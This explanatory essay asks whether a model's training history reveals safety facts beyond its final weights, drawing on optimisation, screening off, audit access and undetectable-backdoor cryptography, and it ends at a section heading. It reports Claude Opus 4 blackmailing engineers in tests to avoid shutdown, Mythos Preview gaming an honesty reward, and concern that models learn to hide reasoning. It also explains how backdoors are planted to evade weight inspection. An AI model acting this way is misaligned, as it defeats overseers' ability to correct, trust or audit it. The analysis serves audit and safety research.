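# Whether a model's training history tells us anything about its safety that its final weights do not

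## What weights and training records are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The weights, the architecture (how the network combines the weights with its input) and the software that runs the network together determine the output for each input. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The software may then use these probabilities to pick the next token at random, so the same question can get different answers even though the weights haven't changed.

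Training sets a model's weights automatically. The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps a very large number of times. A model's *training history* is everything that happened during this process: the data and their order, the random choices, the objective, the settings, the starting weights and every intermediate state. When training ends, the final weights remain, but records of the rest may not. Developers, outside auditors and regulators all have reason to ask whether someone who knows a model's training history can tell anything about its dangers that the finished weights would not show.

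### One step of training

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write a training step as

$$w(t+1) = g(w(t), x(t))$$

where $w(t)$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $x(t)$ for the data used at that step, and $g$ for everything else the update needs, such as the algorithm and its settings. Usually $x(t)$ is a *minibatch*, a small random selection from the data. The reason is cost: as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, going through the whole of a modern dataset before every single step would take far too long. For each example in the minibatch the computer works out the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the *loss* (the measure of error) changes as a weight goes up. It averages the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

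$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}$$

Here $b$ is the number of examples in the minibatch, $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the length of the step.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its output for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. If the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, the gradient is $(wx - y)\cdot x$. The weight is 1.0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the minibatch holds two examples, $(x, y) = (1, 3)$ and $(2, 4)$. The model outputs 1 and 2, both too low by 2. The gradients are $-2 \cdot 1 = -2$ and $-2 \cdot 2 = -4$, which average $-3$. The new weight is $1.0 - 0.1 \cdot (-3) = 1.3$, which moves both outputs towards the correct answers.

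Even this toy example shows that we can't always tell from a weight which data produced it. If we start again from 1.0 with the minibatch $(1, 4)$ and $(3, 4)$, both gradients are $-3$ and the new weight is again 1.3, although this minibatch shares no examples with the earlier one. The same data and settings can also produce different weights if the order of the examples changes. If the computer takes the first two examples one at a time, $(1, 3)$ and then $(2, 4)$, the weight goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.52. In the reverse order, it goes from 1.0 to 1.4 to 1.56.

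In a real run, a pseudo-random number generator determines both the order of the data and the starting weights. One starting number, the *random seed*, determines the generator's entire output. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of a language model called Pythia nine more times each, changing the seeds but keeping the same code, dataset and settings. In their software, a new seed changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the program shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

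Most optimisers (the algorithms that carry out the updates) also keep a memory, which the formula above leaves out. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes *momentum*, in which earlier gradients accumulate and affect the current update. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers for large language models, keeps a running average of the gradients and also takes account of their variance. In the one-weight model, suppose the optimiser stores a number $v$, replaces it at each step with $0.9v$ plus the new gradient, and moves the weight by $-0.1v$. Two copies of the model both have a weight of 1.0, so they give identical answers to every input, and both receive the minibatch with average gradient $-3$. The weight goes to 1.3 in the copy where $v$ was 0, and to 1.12 in the copy where earlier batches had left $v$ at 2.

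So the next update depends on the *training state*, which is the weights plus whatever else the update rule uses. Strictly speaking, a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, but engineers also use the word for a file that holds the full training state. The difference matters when a run has to resume. *SOLAR* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting the learning rate during training, describes a restart that restores the weights, the optimiser state, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data. After a deliberate eightfold jump in the learning rate and a restart of this kind, the run stayed within $3 \times 10^{-7}$ of its reference run and drew exactly the same data. *GeneSpeak-FP* (2026), which covers a model for cell biology, describes a saved file that also holds the optimiser state and the random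 states. Training can therefore continue much more faithfully than it could from the weights alone, but some of the data files are missing, so nobody can replay the run exactly from start to finish.

### History and record

The *training record* is what somebody wrote down or saved of the training history. It can be incomplete, and it can be false.

Training records are usually incomplete, even when developers publish a lot. A Pythia run consists of 143,000 updates, each on a minibatch of 1,024 sequences, but its published record contains only 154 checkpoints, or about one state in a thousand. These are the starting weights, ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. The data and settings are also public, so anyone with enough computing power can recompute the missing states almost exactly. Thudi and colleagues point out that the same step gives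 slightly different numbers on different hardware because of the way computers round.

Pythia is a research model, and most developers release far less. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most so-called open-source models come as weights only, with the dataset and training process kept private. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, a researcher who criticises her field for studying only finished models, says that even companies that give some access to their models' internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is the main exception among recent models. Ai2 (2025), the research institute that built it, describes the release as the "complete model flow", including all 5.9 trillion tokens of training data. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* also lists code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

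Even a record of this size leaves out part of the history. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a software agent that reads technical reports, code and dataset descriptions to trace which other models and datasets went into a release. Developers now use models to write training data, filter it, convert scanned pages into text and grade answers, and each of those models has its own history. For four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3, the agent recovered 1,060 such dependencies, in chains of up to eight links. Some papers did not match the accompanying code, and in several cases the developers had not known of a dependency. The agent finds only dependencies that someone has declared somewhere, so its count is a lower bound.

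Developers can be wrong about much more recent events in their own runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. Until engineers traced the accident to several misconfigurations, even a sincere description of those runs by the people in charge of them would have been false.

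### Why anyone asks how a model was made

The final weights seem to be enough to judge a model's safety. If two training runs on different data end with the same weights, as the two minibatches did above, the models respond identically to every input and no test can tell them apart. In probability terms, the weights *screen off* the training history from the model's behaviour, so once we know the weights, learning the history doesn't change the probability of any behaviour.

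Developers still ask which part of training caused a behaviour. Anthropic did so after its Claude Opus 4 model, in fictional test scenarios, blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* sets out two hypotheses. Either *post-training* (the later stage, which shapes a model into an assistant) had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour came from *pre-training* (the first and longest stage, on a huge body of text) and post-training had failed to discourage it. The company now thinks the second explanation is largely responsible. As part of its evidence, staff put a smaller model through a reduced version of the post-training, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. From this diagnosis, the company learned that it needed to repair its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary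 chat and included no tasks in which the model acts through software tools.

Developers can also use intermediate checkpoints to undo training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, and changed the training tasks before resuming.

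Much of the safety debate concerns less visible cases, such as backdoors. A *backdoor* is a planted weakness or behaviour that someone who knows the trigger or key can use. On other inputs, the model may look entirely normal. An attacker can try to plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests relying on outputs alone are unreliable at finding backdoors. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to hit on it.

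*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge, such as someone's personal data. Thudi and colleagues distinguish exact from approximate unlearning. In exact unlearning, the developer discards the model and retrains from scratch without the unwanted data. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing weights to resemble what retraining would have produced. Exact unlearning is usually too expensive for large models.

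*Data filtering* happens earlier. The developer leaves the material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. A filtered model and an unlearned one may therefore fail the same test for quite different reasons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that an attacker will find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour from a model that could not learn the relevant knowledge during training.

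Three safety questions recur in these cases: what hidden mechanisms a model has, what further training will do to them, and how fast removed knowledge returns. The weights determine the model's present computation, including any hidden mechanisms. If the training history helps to find these mechanisms, it does so only because observers lack the computing power to work out everything that follows from billions of numbers. The other two questions concern future weights, which the update rule computes from the present training state, the new data and the settings. Earlier history affects them only through that state. Anyone who holds the weights can also investigate these two questions by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further on a small, chosen dataset) and looking at the result. A training record would be useful here if it let them predict the results when there are too many trials to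 run.

### Test results, weights, and weights with the record

What someone can learn about a model depends on whether they have only test results (the model's outputs on chosen inputs), the weights, or both the weights and the training record.

The literature on AI audits makes a similar distinction between weights and training records. In Casper and colleagues' terms, an auditor with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with *white-box* access can also see the weights and internal signals and fine-tune the model. Intermediate forms of access include an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the weights without being able to copy them. *Outside-the-box* access covers methods, code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests, as well as deployment details, which are not part of training. Other papers use the terms differently.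 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access to include the training procedure and source code, but typically not the training data, so it groups part of the training record with the weights.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the training record for several reasons. Knowing the methods can reveal shortcuts that point to likely faults, and an auditor can use the findings of internal tests to avoid duplicating work and search the data for planted examples. Documentation also makes developers answerable for their decisions. This is a good reason, but it concerns the developer's conduct, and a careless developer can still produce a harmless model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also combines concerns about the model with concerns about the developer's conduct. It calls for independent checks of developers' claims using non-public information, and gives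 a figure for training compute as an example of such a claim. Outsiders currently see little of this information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which grades the access that outside evaluators receive, finds that no leading company appears to have disclosed training data beyond the lowest grade.

Many disagreements about the value of training records come from comparing different pairs of these holdings. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access together permit far more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Someone who replies that the weights already determine everything the model does has not contradicted them, because that reply compares the weights with the weights plus the record, and for an observer without limits on computation. Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, compared a different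 pair again when it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave tests of inputs and outputs as an example. (Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.)

Experiments have the same problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how well simulated auditors do as they get more queries, more computing power and deeper access to the model. Access to internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who swaps in false outputs, but it mattered less than queries and computing power for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. The paper compares test results with the model's internals, and mentions documentation and logs only as resources that later work could add. It also cites an exercise in which a team with the weights and the training data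 uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the first team had both, the result doesn't show how much its success depended on the training data and how much on the weights.

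## When the weights make the training history redundant

The reply that the weights already determine everything a model does is a claim about probabilities. Its general form is screening off, an idea Hans Reichenbach introduced in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. A fall in the mercury often comes before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. The pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, since someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury. After such a drop, a storm is just as likely even if the barometer is broken and the mercury stays where it was.

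The same relation can hold in a chain of causes. Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, gives the condition for a chain in which A leads to B and B leads to C: once we know that B happened, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of C. For a trained model the chain is

$$H \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$$

where $H$ is the training history, $W$ is the final weights and $Y$ is some later fact, such as whether the model reveals a password in reply to a particular message. The weights screen off the history from $Y$ if

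$$P(Y \mid W, H) = P(Y \mid W)$$

The model may sample its words at random, so the probability on the right can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The equation requires only that the history doesn't change that probability. The history is still a cause of $Y$, since different training would probably have produced different weights. The equation also doesn't establish the direction of causation, because a chain and a common cause produce the same pattern of probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out. We know the direction here because training ends before anyone uses the finished weights.

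Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds Reichenbach's notation unclear about whether his equation must hold for every value of the variables or only for particular ones. The redundancy claim requires it to hold for every possible setting of the weights. Otherwise an observer would have to find out whether the history is irrelevant for this particular model before ignoring it.

Whether the earlier event still tells us anything also depends on how finely we describe the middle of the chain. Salmon discusses a golfer whose ball hits a tree branch and drops into the hole, though he uses the case to argue against a different part of Reichenbach's theory. If we know only that the ball hit a branch, details of the golfer's stroke still help us predict the outcome, because the stroke affected the speed and angle of the impact. They stop helping once we know the ball's exact position, speed and spin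 as it leaves the branch. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reichenbach explains, a variable with many values may screen off two others from each other even when a coarser version of it does not. A test result is a very coarse version of the weights, because it sorts an enormous number of possible settings into two groups, pass and fail.

### How much information the history can add

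Information theory has a matching result, the *data processing inequality*. It uses *mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If $H \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$ is a chain of the kind above, then

$$I(H;Y) \le I(W;Y)$$

In words, processing cannot create information. Whatever connects the history with $Y$ has to pass through the weights, so the history alone can't be more informative about $Y$ than the weights are. That still leaves open whether the history could add something to the weights. Screening off rules this out. It means that $I(H;Y \mid W) = 0$, where the bar stands for "given that we already know $W$", and it follows that

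$$I(W,H;Y) = I(W;Y)$$

Someone with both the weights and the history has exactly as much information about $Y$ as someone with the weights alone.

None of these formulas accounts for how much computation is needed. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so a record of them is redundant for anyone who can factor the product, but it may be the only practical way for anyone else to learn them.

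### A supplier who may have planted a backdoor

Suppose a company buys a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier planted a backdoor, a phrase that makes the model send confidential files to an outside address. The company runs a behavioural test. Clean models pass it 99% of the time, and backdoored models pass it 95% of the time, because the testers rarely hit on the phrase. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor is now

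$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.095}{0.986} \approx 9.6\%$$

The pass has hardly changed the probability that the model has a backdoor. If the company could run further tests that were just as informative and independent of each other, it would need 59 passes in a row to bring that probability below 1%. Real tests would lower it less, because a backdoored model that passes one test because the trigger phrase was missing will probably pass the next for the same reason.

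Suppose the company obtains part of the training record. The supplier trains half its models in-house and has a contractor train the other half. Backdoors end up in 2% of the in-house models and 18% of the contractor's, which averages to the 10% the company started with. The test works equally well on both groups. Once the model passes, the probability that it has a backdoor is 1.9% if the record shows that the supplier trained it in-house and 17.4% if it shows that the contractor did.

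Measured in bits, the initial uncertainty about the backdoor is 0.469. The test removes about 0.005 bits on average, and the record of who trained the model removes about 0.058. The weights remove all 0.469 for an observer who can compute from them whether any phrase sets off the behaviour, for example by running the model on every possible input up to its maximum length. That observer's probability of a backdoor becomes either 0% or 100%, and learning afterwards that the contractor trained the model does not change it.

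Salmon's concept of homogeneity describes the difference between the two observers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a class *homogeneous* with respect to an outcome when no further attribute divides it into parts with different probabilities of that outcome. The models that passed the test are not homogeneous with respect to backdoors, because the place of training divides them into a group with a 1.9% probability of having one and a group with a 17.4% probability. Models with exactly the same weights are homogeneous, because either all of them respond to some phrase in this way or none of them do.

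### The premises of the argument

For the weights to make the history redundant to a particular observer, four things have to be true:

1. The past affects $Y$ only through the model's present state.
2. The weights are the whole of that state.
3. The deployed software faithfully runs the weights that the observer has.
4. The observer can work out from the weights how probable $Y$ is.

Whether the training history can affect $Y$ other than through the weights depends on what $Y$ is. Under the *causal Markov condition*, a modern relative of Reichenbach's principle, the direct causes of a variable screen it off from everything except its own effects. So we can list the direct causes of $Y$ and check whether training affected any of them besides the weights. If $Y$ is the model's answer to a fixed message, the direct causes are the weights, the message, the software and the random draw that picks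 the words. The message is fixed and the draw is new, so the history can affect the answer only through the weights and the software. If $Y$ is "the model causes a leak within a year", the list is much longer and includes people.

The weights are nearly all of the state that determines a model's present answers. Some networks also use *batch normalisation*, a component that keeps running averages of the signals passing through it. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) stresses that the network uses these averages when it runs, although they are separate from the weights that the optimiser adjusts. A file without them is not the complete model. Some methods also update the averages while the released model is in use, so a month-old copy may be out of date.

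For forecasts of further training, the weights can fall well short. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis say that a training procedure has memory when

$$P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t, \mathcal{H}_t) \ne P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $b_t$ for the current minibatch, $\Delta\theta_t$ for the next change in the weights and $\mathcal{H}_t$ for everything that happened before. This is a failure of screening off. Putting the full training state in place of the weights repairs it, because the next update then no longer depends on the history, by construction. Glymour quotes a remark of Reichenbach's that fits this case: two events may screen off a third together when neither does so alone. In the one-weight model with momentum, two copies with the same weight went to 1.3 and 1.12 because their values of $v$ differed. Only the weight and $v$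 together settle the next step.

Much of this extra state fades quickly. If the optimiser multiplies its running average by $\beta$ at every step, the influence of an old gradient halves every $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$ updates, which is about 7 updates for $\beta = 0.9$ and 693 for $\beta = 0.999$. The order of the data can matter for longer. Many training programs use every example once, in random order, before repeating any, so a record of the current pass shows which examples are still to come.

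Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also count the path of the weights as a source of memory, because doing update A and then update B can produce different weights from doing B and then A. The one-weight model, for example, ended at 1.52 or 1.56 depending on the order. But the final weight already reflects that difference. If we know that the weight is 1.52, and we know the rest of the training state, then knowing the order doesn't help us predict the weight's next change. Path dependence is therefore not an additional memory under the survey's own formal condition.

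The premise about software is easier to overlook. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, which slightly changes its behaviour. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a simple case where this would matter. A harmful training example carries a label that is +1 or −1 at random. Later training weakens the example's effect on behaviour, but the final parameter still determines the label exactly. According to the paper, this holds only without noise or rounding. If, for instance, the final value were 0.001 for one label and −0.001 for the other, its sign would reveal the label, but rounding to two decimal places would turn both values into zero. An auditor who received the rounded copy while the developer's servers ran the original could then learn something about the running model from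 a record of the label.

The supplier in the example could also have put the file-sending behaviour into the program that runs the model. Studying the weights would not reveal this, but news of a break-in at the supplier during training would give us more reason to suspect it. The screening-off argument therefore applies to the entire deployed system, including the architecture, the code, any standing instructions and any output filters, rather than the weights alone.

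The premise about computation fails for every real observer of a large model, because no one can work out all the consequences of its weights. Observers work instead from some summary $f(W)$, such as a set of test scores or a map of the model's internal parts. The summary leaves out some of the information in the weights, so $P(Y \mid f(W), H)$ can differ from $P(Y \mid f(W))$, just as the history mattered after the passed test. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no feasible inspection of the weights can detect.

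Claims that a snapshot of a model is not enough often turn out to be about $f(W)$. For example, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows *features*, internal patterns that respond to particular kinds of input, through the saved checkpoints of two Pythia models. It argues that some features arrive late in training, end up in similar positions to earlier ones and "carry far less", and that a snapshot is not enough to tell them apart. But if one feature now contributes less to the model's predictions than another, that is a difference in what the present weights compute, and an unlimited observer could measure it by removing each feature in turn. The paper's evidence is about the methods that researchers apply to snapshots, and the earlier checkpoints may still be worth having for people who depend on those methods.

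### What an unlimited observer still can't get from the weights

An observer with unlimited computing power and a faithful copy of the entire deployed system could still learn about several things from the training history, because the weights don't determine them.

An observer who can find every phrase that makes a model send out files still can't tell from the weights whether anyone else knows those phrases. Suppose two models have identical weights, but in one such a phrase works by accident and in the other a contractor planted it. If ordinary users type the phrase once in a billion messages, a service that handles a million messages a day will leak files about once every three years. The contractor can type it on the first day. A record that the contractor added training examples containing the phrase therefore changes the forecast of harm, even though the two models respond identically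 to every message. An observer who has found the phrase can block it without knowing who else has it. The record matters more if the model has been in use for months and the company has to judge whether somebody has exploited the phrase.

The same problem can arise without any secret, whenever people who shaped the training also influence what the model receives as input. If $x$ stands for the input, the probability of harm is

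$$P(Y \mid W, H) = \sum_x P(Y \mid W, x)\, P(x \mid W, H)$$

Given the weights, the training history adds nothing about how the model responds to a given input, but it can still help predict how likely that input is. For example, an attacker might slip false claims about a company into the training data and then publish web pages that prompt people to ask about that company. In an innocent case, a developer that trained a model on one hospital's records will probably sell it to that hospital, so the training history helps predict the questions. Once the observer knows the inputs, the history again adds no information beyond the weights.

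The training history is also not redundant if we want to learn about other models from the same process. In Reichenbach's example of a common cause, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe often eat at the same restaurant, and tainted food sometimes makes both of them ill. With the numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading man is ill on 17% of nights. The probability rises to 43% if we know that the leading lady is ill, and to 80% if we also know that the food was tainted, so her illness does not screen off the food from his. One model's weights correspond to her illness, the training process to the food, and a second model to his illness. Even if we fully understand the first model, the training record is still informative about the second, for example if it shows that both were trained on the same poisoned dataset.

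An unlimited observer who also had the second model's weights could examine them, but a developer's next model has no weights yet. Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought came from misconfigurations, which can affect later runs until someone corrects them. A thorough study of one finished model might find nothing wrong with it and still give no warning about the next.

The weights may also fail to reveal facts about the past itself. If the developer of the one-weight model had permission to use only one of the two minibatches that lead to 1.3, nobody can tell from that number whether the developer used the permitted one. The data processing inequality applies here too, so an analysis of the weights can't contain more information about the history than the weights do. The argument for redundancy doesn't cover such cases because it requires $Y$ to come after $W$ in the chain, and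 whether a developer obtained consent for its data is settled before the weights exist.

Salmon similarly divided explanations into an *etiological* part, which traces the processes that led to an event, and a *constitutive* part, which describes the processes that make up the event. An unlimited observer could give a complete constitutive explanation of why a model blackmails an engineer in a test by describing every internal step. Whether the behaviour came from pre-training or from a badly designed reward is an etiological question, and two different histories could have led to the same weights.

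### Further training from a fresh optimiser

Forecasts of further training might seem to belong among the exceptions, since the next update depends on more than the weights. Whether they do depends on how we state the question. Suppose $Y$ is the model's response to a specified course of further training from a fresh optimiser. The specification, $D$, fixes the data and their order, the learning rate, the number of steps and the software, and it sets the optimiser's memory to zero. Write $w_k$ for the weights after $k$ of the new steps, $s_k$ for the optimiser's memory and $x_k$ for the data. Each step is then

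$$(w_{k+1}, s_{k+1}) = g(w_k, s_k, x_k), \qquad w_0 = W, \quad s_0 = 0$$

The first step uses only $W$, the zero and the first minibatch. The second uses the results of the first and the next minibatch, and so on to the end. At no step does the computation draw on anything from before $W$. If the program also makes random choices, it makes them with new random numbers that have no connection to the old run. Therefore

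$$P(Y \mid W, D, H) = P(Y \mid W, D)$$

In the one-weight model, resetting $v$ to 0 sends both copies to 1.3, whatever batches they had seen before.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the fresh optimiser, $s_0$ carries over part of the history, as it did for the copy that went to 1.12. If nobody has specified the training, the history may help predict it, because developers tend to repeat their usual methods, and an attacker who helped build the dataset may know which examples would bring back a removed behaviour most quickly.

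Open releases usually contain the weights without the optimiser's memory, so the equation applies when a buyer asks how a released model would turn out after a particular kind of fine-tuning. A buyer with enough computing power can find out by training a copy. Someone who wants to predict the result without doing the training is again a bounded observer, and a record of the training history could help them even though the equation holds. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested this on small networks with 100 new updates and a fresh optimiser. They found no gain from adding a summary of the history to measurements of the current state, but with only six test histories they could have detected only a large gain.

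## Backdoors that inspection of the weights cannot reveal

Anyone can factor 8,051 into 83 × 97 by hand. But if the two primes had 300 digits each, no known method could recover them from their product within a lifetime on today's computers, although multiplying them takes a fraction of a second. So a note that names the primes can be useful even though the product determines them. Readers can check the note with one multiplication, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

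Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of neural network. Their proofs let us work out which parts of a training record would expose the backdoor.

### Information an observer can use

To take account of the cost of computation, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one who has only a certain set of prediction rules, $\mathcal{V}$. Each rule takes what the observer sees, $X$, and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. (The observer must also be free to ignore $X$ and make the same forecast without it.) The uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$ is

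$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

To read the formula, take one rule $f$ and average its surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true. Do this for every rule in $\mathcal{V}$ and keep the lowest average. The *usable information* in $X$ about $Y$, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop from the uncertainty with no input at all, written $\varnothing$:

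$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an army intercepts an encrypted message that reveals whether the enemy will attack, and the odds beforehand are even. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the cipher, so the message gives that observer one bit of information. An observer who can read the language but can't break the cipher gets no usable information from it. If a colleague with the key decrypts the message, this second observer gains the full bit. The decrypted text is only a processed version of the encrypted one, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more ordinary information. Usable information can still rise because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing makes existing information easier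 to use.

That inequality need not hold for an observer with limited computing power, so the training history alone can be more informative about a model's behaviour than the weights. Training can turn a readable sentence in the data into small changes to billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Xu and colleagues discuss an extreme case of such processing, *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has shown that training in general behaves like this.

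*Data Checklist* also describes a conditional form of the measure. If $R$ is the training record and $W$ the weights, the record adds

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W, R)$$

For an unlimited observer, the history adds no information about $Y$ whenever the weights screen off the history from $Y$. For a limited observer, it can add as much as the whole uncertainty about $Y$. For example, suppose the 600-digit product takes the place of the weights, and $Y$ is the last digit of the smaller prime, which can be 1, 3, 7 or 9. As far as anyone knows, the product gives a limited observer nothing usable about $Y$, while the note gives two bits. Since this information is always measured in bits, we can compare very different sources of it, an advantage that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also stresses.

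The definition accounts for how hard a rule is to run, but not for how hard it is to find. If only one product existed, a very short rule with both primes written into it would belong to $\mathcal{V}$, and the primes would count as usable information even though nobody knew them. The measure therefore makes sense here only if we average over many products, so that no single memorised answer works for all of them. Cryptographers build this into their definitions by drawing a new secret at random each time.

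### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle wants to sell customers a service that guarantees approval by changing a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount. The paper defines a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter an application slightly so that it gets the opposite decision.

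The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models produced by this process from models produced by the honest training algorithm. It is *black-box* undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and *white-box* undetectable if it holds even for tests that also receive every weight.

Let $A$ be a test that outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. Its advantage is

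$$\left| P(A(W_b) = 1) - P(A(W_h) = 1) \right|$$

where $W_b$ is a random model from the backdoored process and $W_h$ is one from the honest process. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. The processes are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$ as the length $k$ of the secret grows. They are *statistically indistinguishable* if this holds, at least approximately, for tests with no limit on computation. The *total variation distance* between the two processes is the largest advantage that any test can have:

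$$d_{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \int \left| \rho_b(w) - \rho_h(w) \right| dw$$

Here $\rho_b$ and $\rho_h$ are the probability densities of the weights under the two processes. If both kinds of model are equally common, the best possible test is right with probability $(1 + d_{TV})/2$.

A pseudo-random generator illustrates the difference between computational and statistical undetectability. Suppose it expands a secret seed of 100 bits into a string of 1,000 bits. It can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings, so someone who could try every seed could almost always tell its output from truly random strings. Without that much computing power, nobody could distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses. Similarly, if a backdoor is only computationally undetectable, the weights contain evidence that it was planted, but no feasible test can find it, whereas a statistically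 undetectable backdoor leaves almost no evidence in the weights.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that someone with only black-box access cannot detect. The construction uses *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so an outsider would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Someone who has the weights would also have to forge one, although they might recognise the signature check in the network's structure and learn that the model has a backdoor, without being able to use it.

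White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for networks with one hidden layer. Their main case is the random Fourier features algorithm, which draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The malicious trainer follows this algorithm exactly on the client's unaltered data, but draws the random numbers from a source with a secret pattern. Any efficient test that could detect the pattern could also be used to solve certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers. For a similar network with a different activation function, the proof assumes that a different problem is hard.

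The guarantee holds even if the client sees the training data and the random numbers, so a record of every number the trainer drew doesn't help unless the client also knows how the trainer produced them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could receive a valid cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still end up with a backdoored model. To prevent this, the proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers, or the client would have to supply the numbers.

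The result also limits what a safety certificate can establish. Suppose a training algorithm produces only perfectly robust models, meaning that no small change to an input ever flips the answer. If someone can plant a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to that algorithm, they can produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can flip its answer. No efficient inspection of the finished weights, present or future, could then certify robustness.

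A client may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the answers. This masks small changes planted in the input to trigger the backdoor. The client has to know roughly how large those changes can be. A trainer who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that is triggered by larger changes.

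### Backdoors in obfuscated models

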